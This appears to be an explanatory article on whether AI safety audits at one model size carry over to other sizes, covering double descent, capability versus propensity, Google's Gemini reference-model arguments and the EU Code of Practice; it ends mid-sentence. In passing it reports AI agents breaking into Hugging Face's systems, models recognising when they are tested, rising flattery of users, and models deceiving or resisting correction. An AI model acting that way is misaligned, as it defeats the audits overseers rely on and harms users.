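# Can an evaluation at one model size mislead a pre-deployment audit?

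## What a test at one model size can and cannot show

A pre-deployment audit assesses, before release, whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers commonly build the same kind of model at several sizes, and the one they release may be smaller or larger than the one the auditors tested. Treating a result from one size as evidence about another is reasonable when the measured quantity moves steadily in one direction as models grow, but it does not always do so. In some systems the error rate falls, rises to a peak and falls again as size increases, a pattern called double descent, and some kinds of unsafe behaviour also change direction. An auditor who tested a model on one side of such a peak could approve a model at the top of it.

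### Learned systems, their errors and their audits

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from instructions that somebody wrote. Examples include image classifiers and the language models behind ChatGPT. Most current learned systems are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains that a neural network passes its input through layers of connected nodes, and that each connection has a strength, or weight. When the network gets a training example wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the mistake. A model's parameters are its weights and the other numbers set this way during training, and model size usually means the number of parameters. Language models with one or two billion parameters run on phones and laptops, while large ones have hundreds of billions.

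Developers train a language model in two main stages. Pre-training on huge quantities of text gives the model its general knowledge. Post-training shapes how it responds, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. A developer can post-train two sizes of a model differently, so they may differ in much more than size.

Training error is the share of its own training examples that a model gets wrong, and test error is the share of fresh examples that it gets wrong. For a classifier $h$ and $n$ training examples $(X_i, Y_i)$, Lafon and Thomas (2021), in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*, write the training error $L_n(h)$ and the true error $L(h)$ as

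$$L_n(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[h(X_i) \neq Y_i], \qquad L(h) = \mathbb{P}(h(X) \neq Y).$$

The true error is the probability that the system gets an input wrong, taken over every input it might receive. Nobody can compute it exactly, so testers estimate it from examples they kept out of training. A model too small for its task does badly on both its training examples and new ones (underfitting). A model that has fitted the quirks of its training data may have almost no training error and still do badly on new examples (overfitting).

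In a safety test, auditors estimate a model's unsafe-answer rate from a sample of requests. This rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers when it should refuse. Auditors hope the estimate will hold for the requests real users send.

"Audit" can refer to several kinds of work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses its title term only for rigorous third-party evaluation of the leading developers' systems and practices, and verification of their safety claims, with deep access to non-public information. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, include narrower tests of whether a system discriminates or deceives. Whether outsiders or the developer's own staff do the testing makes no difference to the question of model size.

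### Four uses of one result

Let $f(N)$ be the unsafe-answer rate of a model with $N$ parameters. The function $f$ is monotonic if, as $N$ grows, it either never falls or never rises. It is non-monotonic if it rises over one range of sizes and falls over another. Suppose an auditor tests a model of size $N_0$ and finds a rate below some limit $c$.

If the developer releases the same model the auditor tested, the audit only has to support the claim that $f(N_0) \le c$, and the auditor has measured $f(N_0)$. Peaks in the curve at smaller or larger sizes would not affect the result.

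Even a test of the same model that will be deployed can mislead, for reasons unrelated to the scaling curve. A measured rate of 4% from 1,000 requests has a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, so the true rate could be above a limit of 5%. The requests may also differ from those of real users; *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues that testing before release cannot fully anticipate behaviour in complex social settings. Models have also become better at telling tests from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Finally, the deployed model may not be the same as the one tested. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The sketch specifies the number of parameters, the training, the safeguards and who has access,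 and it requires a new case once improvements to the system use up a stated margin.

A pass at $N_0$ carries over to a smaller model of size $N$ if the rate $f$ rises or stays level from $N$ to $N_0$. For a pass to carry over to a larger model, $f$ must fall or stay level above $N_0$. One test cannot establish either condition because it measures $f$ at only one size. A monotonic curve cannot meet both conditions unless it is flat. A non-monotonic curve with its highest point at $N_0$ would let one pass clear every other size, but an auditor would have to know that the peak was there.

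An auditor can assume less when the model's size is between two tested sizes. If both tested sizes pass and the curve is monotonic between them, every rate in that interval lies between the two measured rates and also passes. Interpolation is therefore the safest of the three transfers. But the inference doesn't hold if the curve peaks inside the interval, and the results at the two ends may show no sign of a peak.

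### Three sizes and a limit

In this invented example, a developer has trained three language models in the same way. On a standard set of harmful requests, the model with 1 billion parameters gives unsafe answers 4% of the time, the one with 3 billion 9%, and the one with 10 billion 3%. These rates are exact, with no sampling error. The limit for release is 5%.

The upper half of the table shows the errors an auditor will make by testing one model size and assuming the verdict holds for the others. The lower half covers auditors who tested two sizes and drew a straight line through the results, with size on a logarithmic scale.

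| Invented example: size tested | Result | Conclusion about the untested sizes | Actual position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4%, pass | 3 and 10 billion pass | Wrong about 3 billion |
| 3 billion | 9%, fail | 1 and 10 billion fail | Wrong about both |
| 10 billion | 3%, pass | 1 and 3 billion pass | Wrong about 3 billion |
| 1 and 10 billion | Both pass | 3 billion passes, at about 3.5% | Wrong: 9% |
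| 1 and 3 billion | Pass, then fail | 10 billion fails, at about 14.5% | Wrong: 3% |
| 3 and 10 billion | Fail, then pass | 1 billion fails, at about 14.5% | Wrong: 4% |

Every verdict on a tested model is correct. All the mistakes are in the third column, and testing a second size does not remove them. An auditor with results at 1 and 10 billion parameters still underestimates the middle model's rate by more than half, even though two passes and a gentle downward trend look like better evidence than one pass.

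The mistakes have different consequences. A developer who releases the 3-billion model based on the 1-billion result expects 40,000 unsafe answers per million requests of this kind and gets 90,000. A developer who shelves the other two models because the middle one failed loses two products that met the limit. Even the correct guesses in the table are poor evidence, because the auditor who tested only the smallest model is right about the largest even though the rate more than doubled at the middle size before falling again.

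Whether the hump misleads an auditor also depends on the pass/fail limit. A non-monotonic curve produces wrong verdicts only when it crosses that limit. At a limit of 10% all three models pass, and at 2% all three fail, so an auditor who tested any one of them would reach the right verdict on the other two.

### How the released size comes to differ from the tested one

Early in development the large model does not exist yet, so developers experiment on small prototypes. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, call these proxy models and give the example of a 1-billion-parameter model standing in for a 90-billion-parameter one. They cite one group that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from proxies that used a thousandth of the computing power. But most such successes concern the model's average error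 in predicting text, which changes smoothly with size. A behaviour that appears only above some size will not appear in any proxy below that size. König and colleagues also point out that experiments on proxies alone cannot show that proxies are reliable, so someone has to check at the larger scale. The same reasoning applies directly to audits.

Two papers are more hopeful about small experiments, within limits. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) attributes much of their bad reputation to small models' sensitivity to training settings, which careful researchers can handle, but acknowledges that such experiments have limited ability to predict large-scale outcomes. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) finds that training proxy models in very small steps makes their results about training data carry over better to large models, and notes that few studies have examined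 when proxy results transfer. Both papers are about designing models, and neither tests whether the results of a safety evaluation transfer.

After training, results from a larger model are usually applied to smaller ones. Developers often release models of different sizes as a family, with cheaper members for routine work, and a single product may contain more than one. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models of different sizes. Models sold under one brand name may differ in more than parameter count. König and colleagues use "family" for models that share central parts of their training recipe, but a common brand name does not guarantee that, and developers often don't disclose the mix of training data. The direction of the difference between sizes may also change from one generation to the next. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), Google's larger Gemini 2.5 model flattered users more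 than the smaller one did, but in the next generation the smaller model flattered them more.

Developers can also make small models from large ones. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger and usually larger "teacher". In pruning, the developer removes parts of a trained model, then usually trains it a little more to recover lost performance.

Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed whole layers from four small language models and measured six abilities before and after. Removing two of the sixteen layers from a 1.2-billion-parameter Llama model eliminated its ability to call software tools and left it with 43% of its score for following instructions. Its safety score fell from 0.83 to about 0.62 before any repair. That score averages how often a model refuses unsafe requests and how often it answers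 harmless ones, so a model that refused everything would score 0.5. An auditor who placed the pruned model on the family's size curve would expect almost no change, since it had lost only an eighth of its layers. That expectation fails because a pruned model differs from one trained at the smaller size from the start and need not lie on the same curve, which is a separate problem from peaks in the curve.

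Auditors may also be unable to choose which model they test. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that they could not query the main model involved. This investigation followed an incident, but a pre-deployment auditor with the same restriction would have to reason from some other model.

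### Capability and propensity

Even a perfectly known curve describes only one quantity, and auditors are usually interested in at least two, capability and propensity. Capability is what a model can do when pushed to do it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) defines capability philosophically: a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Propensity is what the model tends to do in ordinary use. A model may be able to write convincing lies but rarely lie, or it may lie often but badly.

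Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, express the difference mathematically. In the standard model of ability testing, a system with capability $\theta$ succeeds on a task of difficulty $b$ with probability

$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $a$ sets how sharply success depends on the gap. More capability never hurts. For a propensity they replace the single threshold with a band from $b_l$ to $b_u$:

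$$P = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta)),$$

with $A$ a constant that scales the peak to 1. Success is now likely only inside the band. Their example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so a system that is too cautious picks wrongly and so does a reckless one.

They did not study model size, but their formula implies that if caution increased steadily with size, scores on such a task would rise as models entered the band and fall as they left it. Scores that rise and then fall with size can therefore result from a trait that only increases.

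The best evidence that the ability to plan and the tendency to avoid danger improve at different rates as models grow comes from robot planning. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models tasks such as putting down a knife with a child nearby. Leaving the knife on the table completes the task, but putting it in a closed drawer completes it safely. They scored how often a plan would work and, separately, how often it avoided the danger, whether or not it would work. Between Llama models of 3 billion and 405 billion parameters, the share of tasks with workable plans rose from 0.5% to 52.5%, while the share with plans that avoided the danger rose from 41.4% to 52.0%.

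The share of plans that were both workable and safe was also close to the product of the two scores. By that rule, the larger model produces safe, workable plans for about 27% of tasks, compared with 0.2% for the smaller model, but workable, dangerous plans also rise from about 0.3% of tasks to about 25%. Whether size appears to help therefore depends on which of these figures an auditor reports. Danger avoidance is also an imperfect measure of propensity, because a model that endangers a child may have failed to notice the child rather than disregarded it.

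Other comparisons support the same conclusion but control less well for model size. *PropensityBench* (2025) describes general capability as "largely decoupled" from the tendency to take unsafe actions, across models from different developers. Within one family, *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, finds that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. Anthropic does not publish the sizes of these models, so this comparison uses capability as a proxy for size.

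Propensities also differ from one another in how they change with model size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) collects studies in which larger models judge their own certainty better and flatter users more. An auditor who finds that the largest model in a family cannot carry out a cyberattack has some reason to expect the same of the smaller models, because this skill usually grows with size. If the largest model can carry out the attack but declines to, the growth of skill with size gives no reason to expect the smaller models to decline.

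## How developers and regulators carry results across sizes

Developers already clear smaller models based on tests of larger ones. Google discloses this practice in its model cards, short public documents describing how it built and tested each version of its Gemini language models. The European Union has a similar rule in a code of practice that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Both Google's practice and the EU rule rely on a reference model, a fully assessed model whose results support claims about another one.

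### Google's cheaper models

Google sells Gemini in tiers. In the third generation, Pro was the top tier, Flash cost less, and Flash-Lite cost the least. For the gravest risks, Google tests whether a model has reached a "critical capability level" (CCL), which it defines in its Gemini 3 Pro safety report as the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route if nobody added safeguards. The levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. A more exploratory set covers models that act against their developers' intentions.

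Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) argued that Flash was unlikely to reach a Critical Capability Level (CCL) because Gemini 3 Pro had reached none and Flash is "less capable" than Pro. On that basis, Google relied on Pro's results and judged Flash acceptable for release. Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Model Card* (2026) repeated the argument with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the reference.

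Google did test Flash itself for more ordinary misbehaviour. Automated tests checked its answers against Google's content policies, in text, in several languages and in response to images. Specialists from outside the development team also tested it by hand, and it had to meet set thresholds on child safety. So Google measured what Flash tends to do and inferred the limit of what Flash can do from a stronger model. That was the right choice, because it is safer to infer a model's capabilities from another model than to infer its behaviour. However, Google DeepMind gives only changes from the previous Flash model, such as a fall of 3.1 percentage points on the text safety test, so a reader cannot work out how often Flash breaks the policies or whether it does so more than Pro.

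Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a new frontier model gets a full assessment before its first release outside the company. A later version needs another only if it has meaningful new capabilities or material gains in performance, and Google also believes the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. The framework sets no numerical threshold for "material". To decide whether a new version needs a full assessment, staff compare it with the last version that had one. They look at its origin, its size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks, and they may run light versions of the dangerous-capability tests. If staff compared each version only with the one before it, small gains could add up to a large one that nobody had tested.

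Google also keeps a "safety buffer" by setting an alert threshold below each critical capability level (CCL), according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). If a frontier model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of testing will reach the CCL. Because this assumption is about the pace of progress, it covers more capable successors as well as weaker models. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed under the alert thresholds in every domain except cyberattacks, where Google tested it further and found it below the CCL.

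### When the cheaper model scores higher

By May 2026, "less capable" no longer described Google's new Flash model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that the model scored 57.9% on a test of financial analysis, against 43.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 83.6% against 78.2% on multi-step work with software tools. Flash trailed on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of academic reasoning (40.2% to 44.4%), and on abstract puzzles (72.1% to 77.1%). Google kept 3.1 Pro as the reference but now argued that 3.5 Flash had no "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" in the areas its framework covers.

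Google used the same argument for two models in July, in Google DeepMind's model cards *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026). The table compares both models with their reference, using the scores on those cards.

| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro (reference) | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | 54.2% | 58.7% | 54.2% |
| Terminal-bench 2.1 (work in a computer terminal) | 73.8% | 78.0% | 54.0% |
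| MLE-Bench (machine learning engineering) | 42.6% | 63.9% | 39.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 76.2% | 83.0% | 74.0% |
| GDPVal-AA v2 (office work, rating) | 965 | 1421 | 1140 |
| MRCR v2 (long documents, 128,000 tokens) | 84.9% | 91.8% | 72.2% |

The argument looks reasonable for Flash-Lite, which beats its reference on only one of these six tests and ties on another. It looks much weaker for 3.6 Flash, which beat 3.1 Pro on all ten results that its card gives for both models, including 49% to 12% on long software engineering tasks. Google said it used 3.1 Pro because it was the most generally capable model when the card came out. That may be true on tests the card leaves out, such as the two reasoning tests on which 3.5 Flash had trailed. But one of the large gains, 21 points on machine learning engineering, is close to a risk that the framework covers. Google DeepMind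 reports the outcome of its comparison in the risk domains but not the scores, so outsiders cannot check whether that gain was immaterial.

For cyberattacks, Google supplemented the comparison with additional tests on both 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, because earlier Gemini 3 models had already reached the alert threshold. It found both models below the critical capability level (CCL).

In August, Google DeepMind gave a Flash model its own full assessment. *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the model reached no Critical Capability Level but did reach the alert threshold for CBRN weapons, which 3.1 Pro had stayed below in February. Some expert testers obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of both attack scenarios, although average scores were modest and the model needed expert steering to give certain details. The two assessments are not strictly comparable because Google revised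 its framework between them. Google had also cleared 3.6 Flash, the model from which it developed 3.7 Flash, based on 3.1 Pro's results. Those results cannot show whether the Flash line had already reached the alert threshold in July.

The buffer worked here, since the later model set off the alarm while staying below the level that the alarm protects. But the results count against the assumption that a Pro model marks the upper limit for the cheaper tiers. Gemini 3.7 Flash was also better than 3.1 Pro at recognising when it was being tested, although it could not get around the restrictions. A good result on a behaviour test is weaker evidence when the model can tell that it is being tested, so the reference model's good conduct would have been a poor guide to how 3.7 Flash behaves.

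For the next release, *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (Google DeepMind, 2026) relies on a closer reference, 3.7 Flash, a model from the same tier that Google had assessed in full only a month before. Because 3.7 Flash had reached the alert thresholds for both CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, the buffer could no longer support the conclusion in those two domains. The card describes no extra testing in either, and the conclusion rests on Google's finding that 3.8 Flash was not materially more capable there. Its score for unsafe answers across languages worsened by 5.4 points. Google called this a slight regression, and its reviewers judged the flagged answers across its safety tests to be overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. Even so, the tendency to give unsafe answers changed between two models of the same tier while, by Google's account, dangerous capabilities barely did. Google detected the change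 only because it ran the language test on 3.8 Flash itself.

None of these cards gives a parameter count, so outsiders cannot plot the models against size. They can only infer from tier and price that Flash is smaller than Pro, and Google's later products make even that inference difficult. Google's *See what 14 builders are making with Gemini 4 models* describes three tiers by the work they suit: Carbon for advanced reasoning and long projects, Hydrogen for fast everyday coding, and Neon in between. Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* reported that Neon launched at $3 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads), while the stronger Carbon was on promotion at $2.

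### OpenAI and Anthropic

Fortune reported in 2025 that OpenAI published no technical safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI may still have tested GPT-4.1, but this reason gives outsiders less to examine than Google's does because it doesn't include a reference model they could compare with GPT-4.1.

The same article quotes a Google spokesperson promising a fuller safety report "once per model family". An AI governance expert objected that this might leave out versions Google had trained further for purposes such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model. His objection is about training and would hold even if the versions were the same size, but it applies to tiers as well.

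In 2025, Anthropic published a single system card, a long safety report, for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It covers pre-deployment tests, agent safety and whether the models' behaviour matches what people intend. A joint report can give separate results for each model. Where it doesn't, a result is direct evidence only about the model that was tested, and applying it to the other model is an inference. Readers then have to check which model took each test.

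### The European rule

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, describes the Code as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025. Developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted the safety chapter in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* as chairs and vice-chairs of the working groups. The chapter covers only the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", and names four such risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.

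Appendix 2 of the chapter lets a developer treat one model as "similarly safe or safer" than another. The developer has to make the case separately for each risk, so a model may qualify on cyberattack risk but not on manipulation risk. The developer first chooses a safe reference model, which must meet three conditions.

- The reference has been through the Code's full process of risk assessment, its developer has found the risks acceptable, and the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, has received the report. A model that was on the market before the chapter came out is excused from all this.
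- The developer knows enough about the reference's design, capabilities, propensities and safeguards, and about its affordances, such as the tools it can use. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models. It also assumes it for any other model whose parameters, and all the other information that a full assessment would need, are available to the developer.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference's risks are unacceptable.

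The exemption for older models is a weakness because it lets a developer start from a model that nobody has assessed to the Code's standard, provided that no one has reasonable grounds for thinking it unsafe.

The developer then compares the new model with the reference, and again there are three conditions.

- After working through the ways in which harm could come about, the developer foresees no materially different scenario for the new model.
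- The new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on every relevant light-weight benchmark. Developers may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
- There are no known differences in design, capabilities, propensities, affordances or safeguards that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in the risk, and no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

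Developers must also build in "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and for gaps in what they know about the reference. Under the Code, they choose the width themselves. If the reference later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

These conditions cover size only if it counts as a relevant detail of a model's design. A developer can use a small model as the reference for a larger one, as long as the larger one scores no higher. Whether a model qualifies can depend on which benchmarks count as "relevant", as Gemini 3.6 Flash shows. Its card does not invoke the Code, but if Google had to satisfy the second condition with 3.1 Pro as the reference, it could hardly call a rise from 12% to 49% minor. It would have to argue that long software engineering tasks are not a relevant benchmark for the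 risk in question, which is plausible for manipulation but much harder to defend for cyberattacks.

Samwald and colleagues exempt the developer of a similarly safe model from two duties that normally apply. The first is to have independent evaluators test the model before release. The second is to give outside researchers, once the model is on the market, free access to the most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any written reasoning that the two produce. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer may also be exempt from publishing summaries of its safety reports. It must still test the model itself and justify its use of the rule to the AI Office.

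### What lower scores can establish

The first argument for the rule is that a proper assessment takes a lot of expert time. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 working days appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods, with teams who know both the models and the field in which harm might occur. Google's full assessment of 3.7 Flash included behavioural studies with human participants and attempts by experts to extract weapons information, and 3.8 Flash followed a month later. Few people can do this work, and assessing a weaker model leaves them less time for the strongest one, where a new danger is most likely to appear first.

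The rule also does not depend on risk moving steadily with size, the assumption behind the main error described earlier, because it requires the developer to run light tests on the model it wants to release. In the invented example of three language models, a light test of the middle one would have exposed its high rate of unsafe answers.

In place of steady change with size, the rule assumes that a model with lower benchmark scores is also less dangerous. How far that holds depends on why the reference model passed. Let $c$ be the chance that a model can carry out some harmful task when pushed, and $p$ the chance that it goes ahead in ordinary use. If the two are independent, the rate of harm is

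$$h = c \times p \le c.$$

If the reference model passed because it could not do the task, its $c$ was already below the acceptable limit. A model with a lower $c$ must then also pass, however badly it behaves, because $p$ cannot exceed 1. The first Gemini 3 Flash argument is strong for this reason. The reasoning applies especially well to deliberate misuse, because an attacker may get around a model's refusals and push $p$ towards 1 anyway.

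A reference model may be capable of a harmful task but pass because it seldom attempts the task. In an invented example with a limit of 3%, a reference model with $c$ = 40% and $p$ = 5% causes harm in 2% of cases and passes. A smaller model with $c$ = 30% and $p$ = 20% is less capable but causes harm in 6% of cases, twice the limit. A smaller model's lower capability scores therefore cannot rule out that it exceeds the limit. Such scores are least informative about loss of control, where the danger comes partly from a model's own tendency to deceive or to resist correction.

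The Code leaves propensity mainly to its third condition. The second is worded for capability tests, on which a lower score means less danger, whereas a lower score on a test that counts correct refusals means more. But the third condition covers only differences that are known or foreseeable, and a developer that has not measured how often its smaller model refuses may not know of one. The Code requires developers to evaluate a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", but the "and/or" appears to leave them some choice. An auditor could fix most of this problem with modest effort by measuring refusals and similar behaviour directly on the smaller model, as Google does with its content tests, and carrying over results only for capabilities. Whether small models actually behave worse than large ones is a separate empirical question.

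The most capable system overall may not be the most capable in every domain. The 3.1 Flash-Lite card relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro with Deep Think, a mode that uses more computing on each answer, as Google's most generally capable system. Yet in Google DeepMind's cyberattack tests, that mode did considerably worse than the ordinary mode once the cost of the extra computing was included. Google had tested both modes in that domain, so this didn't cause a problem. A developer that chose its reference system by general reputation and tested only that system could have set the wrong reference level for cyberattack capability.

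A cheap model may also reach far more people. Google markets Flash-Lite for high-volume work such as translation and document processing. If a model gives a dangerous answer half as often as its reference model but handles ten times as many requests, it gives five times as many dangerous answers. Benchmark scores don't measure the number of users, but the Code lists it among the sources of systemic risk, so a developer ought to consider it under the third condition.

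The waivers are harder to defend than the comparison. The developer chooses the reference model, decides which benchmarks are relevant and sets the margin. If its claim succeeds, the outside evaluators who might have found a mistake lose their guaranteed access to the model. The AI Office sees the written justification, but that can omit a difference nobody looked for. If outside evaluators spent even a few days on the comparison, they could check the choice of benchmarks and rerun some, and the rule would still save most of the work that makes it attractive.

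## Why test error can peak at a middle size

The invented example of three language models gave no reason why the middle one did worst. Linear regression, one of the simplest learned systems, provides one. Its test error can also peak at a middle size, and the algebra that shows why is short enough to follow in full.

A linear regression predicts a number, such as the price of a house, as a weighted sum of features, such as floor area and age. Training sets the weights, or coefficients. A model with $p$ features has $p$ coefficients, so $p$ is its size. Each of the $n$ training examples pairs feature values with a label, which is the true weighted sum plus random noise. The usual training method, least squares, picks the coefficients that minimize the total squared error on the training examples.

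### How a fit magnifies noise

Suppose there is one feature and one training example. The true coefficient is $\beta$, the feature value is $x$, and the label is $y = \beta x + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the noise. Only one coefficient fits this example exactly:

$$b = \frac{y}{x} = \beta + \frac{\varepsilon}{x}.$$

If the noise is 1 and $x$ is 0.1, the coefficient is wrong by 10. The model still fits the training example perfectly, but it may be useless on any other.

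More examples fix this problem. With 100 examples of the same feature, no single coefficient can match every label, so least squares finds the one that fits best overall. Positive and negative noise mostly cancel, and the coefficient is usually off by only about 0.1 if feature values and noise are both typically about 1.

Adding more features also makes the fit less sensitive to noise. With one example and 100 features, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the label exactly. The minimum-norm solution is the set with the smallest sum of squares. It spreads the fit across all 100 features, so noise of size 1 in the label moves the coefficients by a total distance of only about 0.1. But one example gives information about only one direction in a 100-dimensional space, so the fit recovers on average just 1% of the squared signal (the sum of the squared true coefficients).

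The same thing happens with many examples and many features. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, separates the fitted coefficients into two parts:

$$\hat\beta = X^{\dagger}y = X^{\dagger}X\beta + X^{\dagger}\varepsilon.$$

Here $X$ is the table of feature values, with one row per example, and $X^{\dagger}$ is its pseudoinverse, the matrix that turns labels into minimum-norm least-squares coefficients. The first part comes from the signal and is never longer than the signal. The second part comes from noise and can be very large when the number of features $p$ is close to the number of examples $n$.

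With 1,000 features, an example added after the first 100 still has about 90% of its squared length in directions that no earlier example covered, so a small change to the coefficients is enough to match its label. After 999 examples, only about 0.1% of a new example's squared length lies in an uncovered direction. An exact fit must still match the new label, including its noise, but the coefficients can change only along that direction if they are to keep fitting the earlier examples. Because the new example barely extends in that direction, the coefficients have to move a long way to change its prediction slightly, just as they did when $x$ was 0.1.

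The interpolation threshold is the smallest size at which a model can fit its training data exactly. In this kind of regression, it is $p = n$. Below the threshold, the fit averages out noise, but less well as $p$ approaches $n$. At the threshold, only one solution fits the data exactly, and its coefficients are usually very large. Above the threshold, many solutions fit exactly, and the minimum-norm rule picks one with smaller coefficients.

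Developers do not have to impose this rule deliberately. *Double Descent* (Christensen, 2024) proves that if gradient descent, which adjusts the coefficients step by step to reduce training error, starts with every coefficient at zero, the only solution it can settle on is the minimum-norm one. Each step adds a combination of the training examples to the coefficients, so they never move in a direction that the examples do not cover, and only one exact fit lies entirely within the covered directions. If training starts elsewhere, any part of the starting point outside those directions stays in the final model. Two models of the same size, both with no training error, can therefore make different predictions. Christensen also warns that models with more coefficients than examples have no general guarantee of predicting well, even when they are correct and the noise is small, because the data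 contain no information about the uncovered directions.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls this kind of preference a soft inductive bias. A flexible model can represent complicated solutions, but its training favours simple ones that fit equally well. On this view, extra parameters help past the threshold because they widen the range of solutions from which training can select a simple one.

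### The error on each side of the threshold

A model's excess risk is the average squared gap between its prediction for a new example and the best possible prediction. It excludes the noise in the new example's label, which no model could predict. Statisticians divide excess risk into bias and variance. Bias is the error that would remain if they averaged the fitted model over many draws of the training noise. Variance is the error that comes from the particular noise in one draw.

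Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give the excess risk of minimum-norm least squares when $n$ and $p$ are both large and the features are isotropic, meaning here that they are independent and on the same scale. With $g = p/n$, noise variance $s$ and squared signal $r$, it is

$$R(g) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{s\,g}{1-g} & \text{for } g < 1, \\[2ex] r\left(1-\dfrac{1}{g}\right) + \dfrac{s}{g-1} & \text{for } g > 1. \end{cases}$$

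Below the threshold, the error is all variance, which grows without limit as $g$ approaches 1. Above the threshold, $n$ examples cover only $n$ of the $p$ directions. The fit keeps a share $n/p = 1/g$ of the squared signal on average and loses the rest, which gives the bias term $r(1-1/g)$. This term rises with size, but the variance term $s/(g-1)$ falls as the noise spreads over more features, and that fall produces the second descent.

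The table works this out for a noise variance of 1 and a squared signal of 4.

| Features per example, $g$ | Bias | Variance | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 0.4 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 0.1 | 3.7 |

An auditor who tested models at $g = 0.5$ and $g = 2$ would measure risks of 1 and 3. A straight line between them, with size on a logarithmic scale, gives about 1.9 at $g = 0.9$ and 2.1 at $g = 1.1$. The true risks are roughly five times as high, and the gap grows without bound as $g$ approaches the threshold.

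A model that always predicted zero would have a risk of 4. By the formula, every model between $g = 0.8$ and $g = 1.33$ has a higher risk. With 1,000 training examples, this range runs from 800 to about 1,333 features. Even an auditor who doubled the model size between tests could miss this range, because its upper end is only 1.67 times its lower end.

Training error doesn't reveal the peak either. Below the threshold, the average squared training error is $s(1-g)$, so it falls steadily as the model grows. At $g = 0.9$ it is only 0.1, while the excess risk on new examples is 9. From $g = 1$ onwards it is zero, so it doesn't show that models just past the threshold do far worse on new examples than models twice their size.

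The formula, however, assumes that the true relationship uses exactly the $p$ features the model has, with the same total signal spread across them. Moving from 500 features to 2,000 therefore changes the task as well as the model. The smallest models look best because their tasks involve very few features, and their risk approaches zero, so the curve has no first descent. The largest model isn't the best either, because the risk reaches a second low point of 3 at $g = 2$ and then climbs back towards 4 as the share of directions covered by the examples shrinks towards zero.

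The assumption that the features are Gaussian is also artificial. *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) calls the theorem for such features well known, but notes that they amount to white noise and often have little practical use in modern machine learning.

### Adding features to one fixed task

Auditors usually want to compare models on the same task. In a misspecified regression, the labels depend on more features than the model has, and a larger model includes more of them. Let $k$ be the share of the squared signal that belongs to the included features. Hastie and colleagues show that, for isotropic features, the risk becomes

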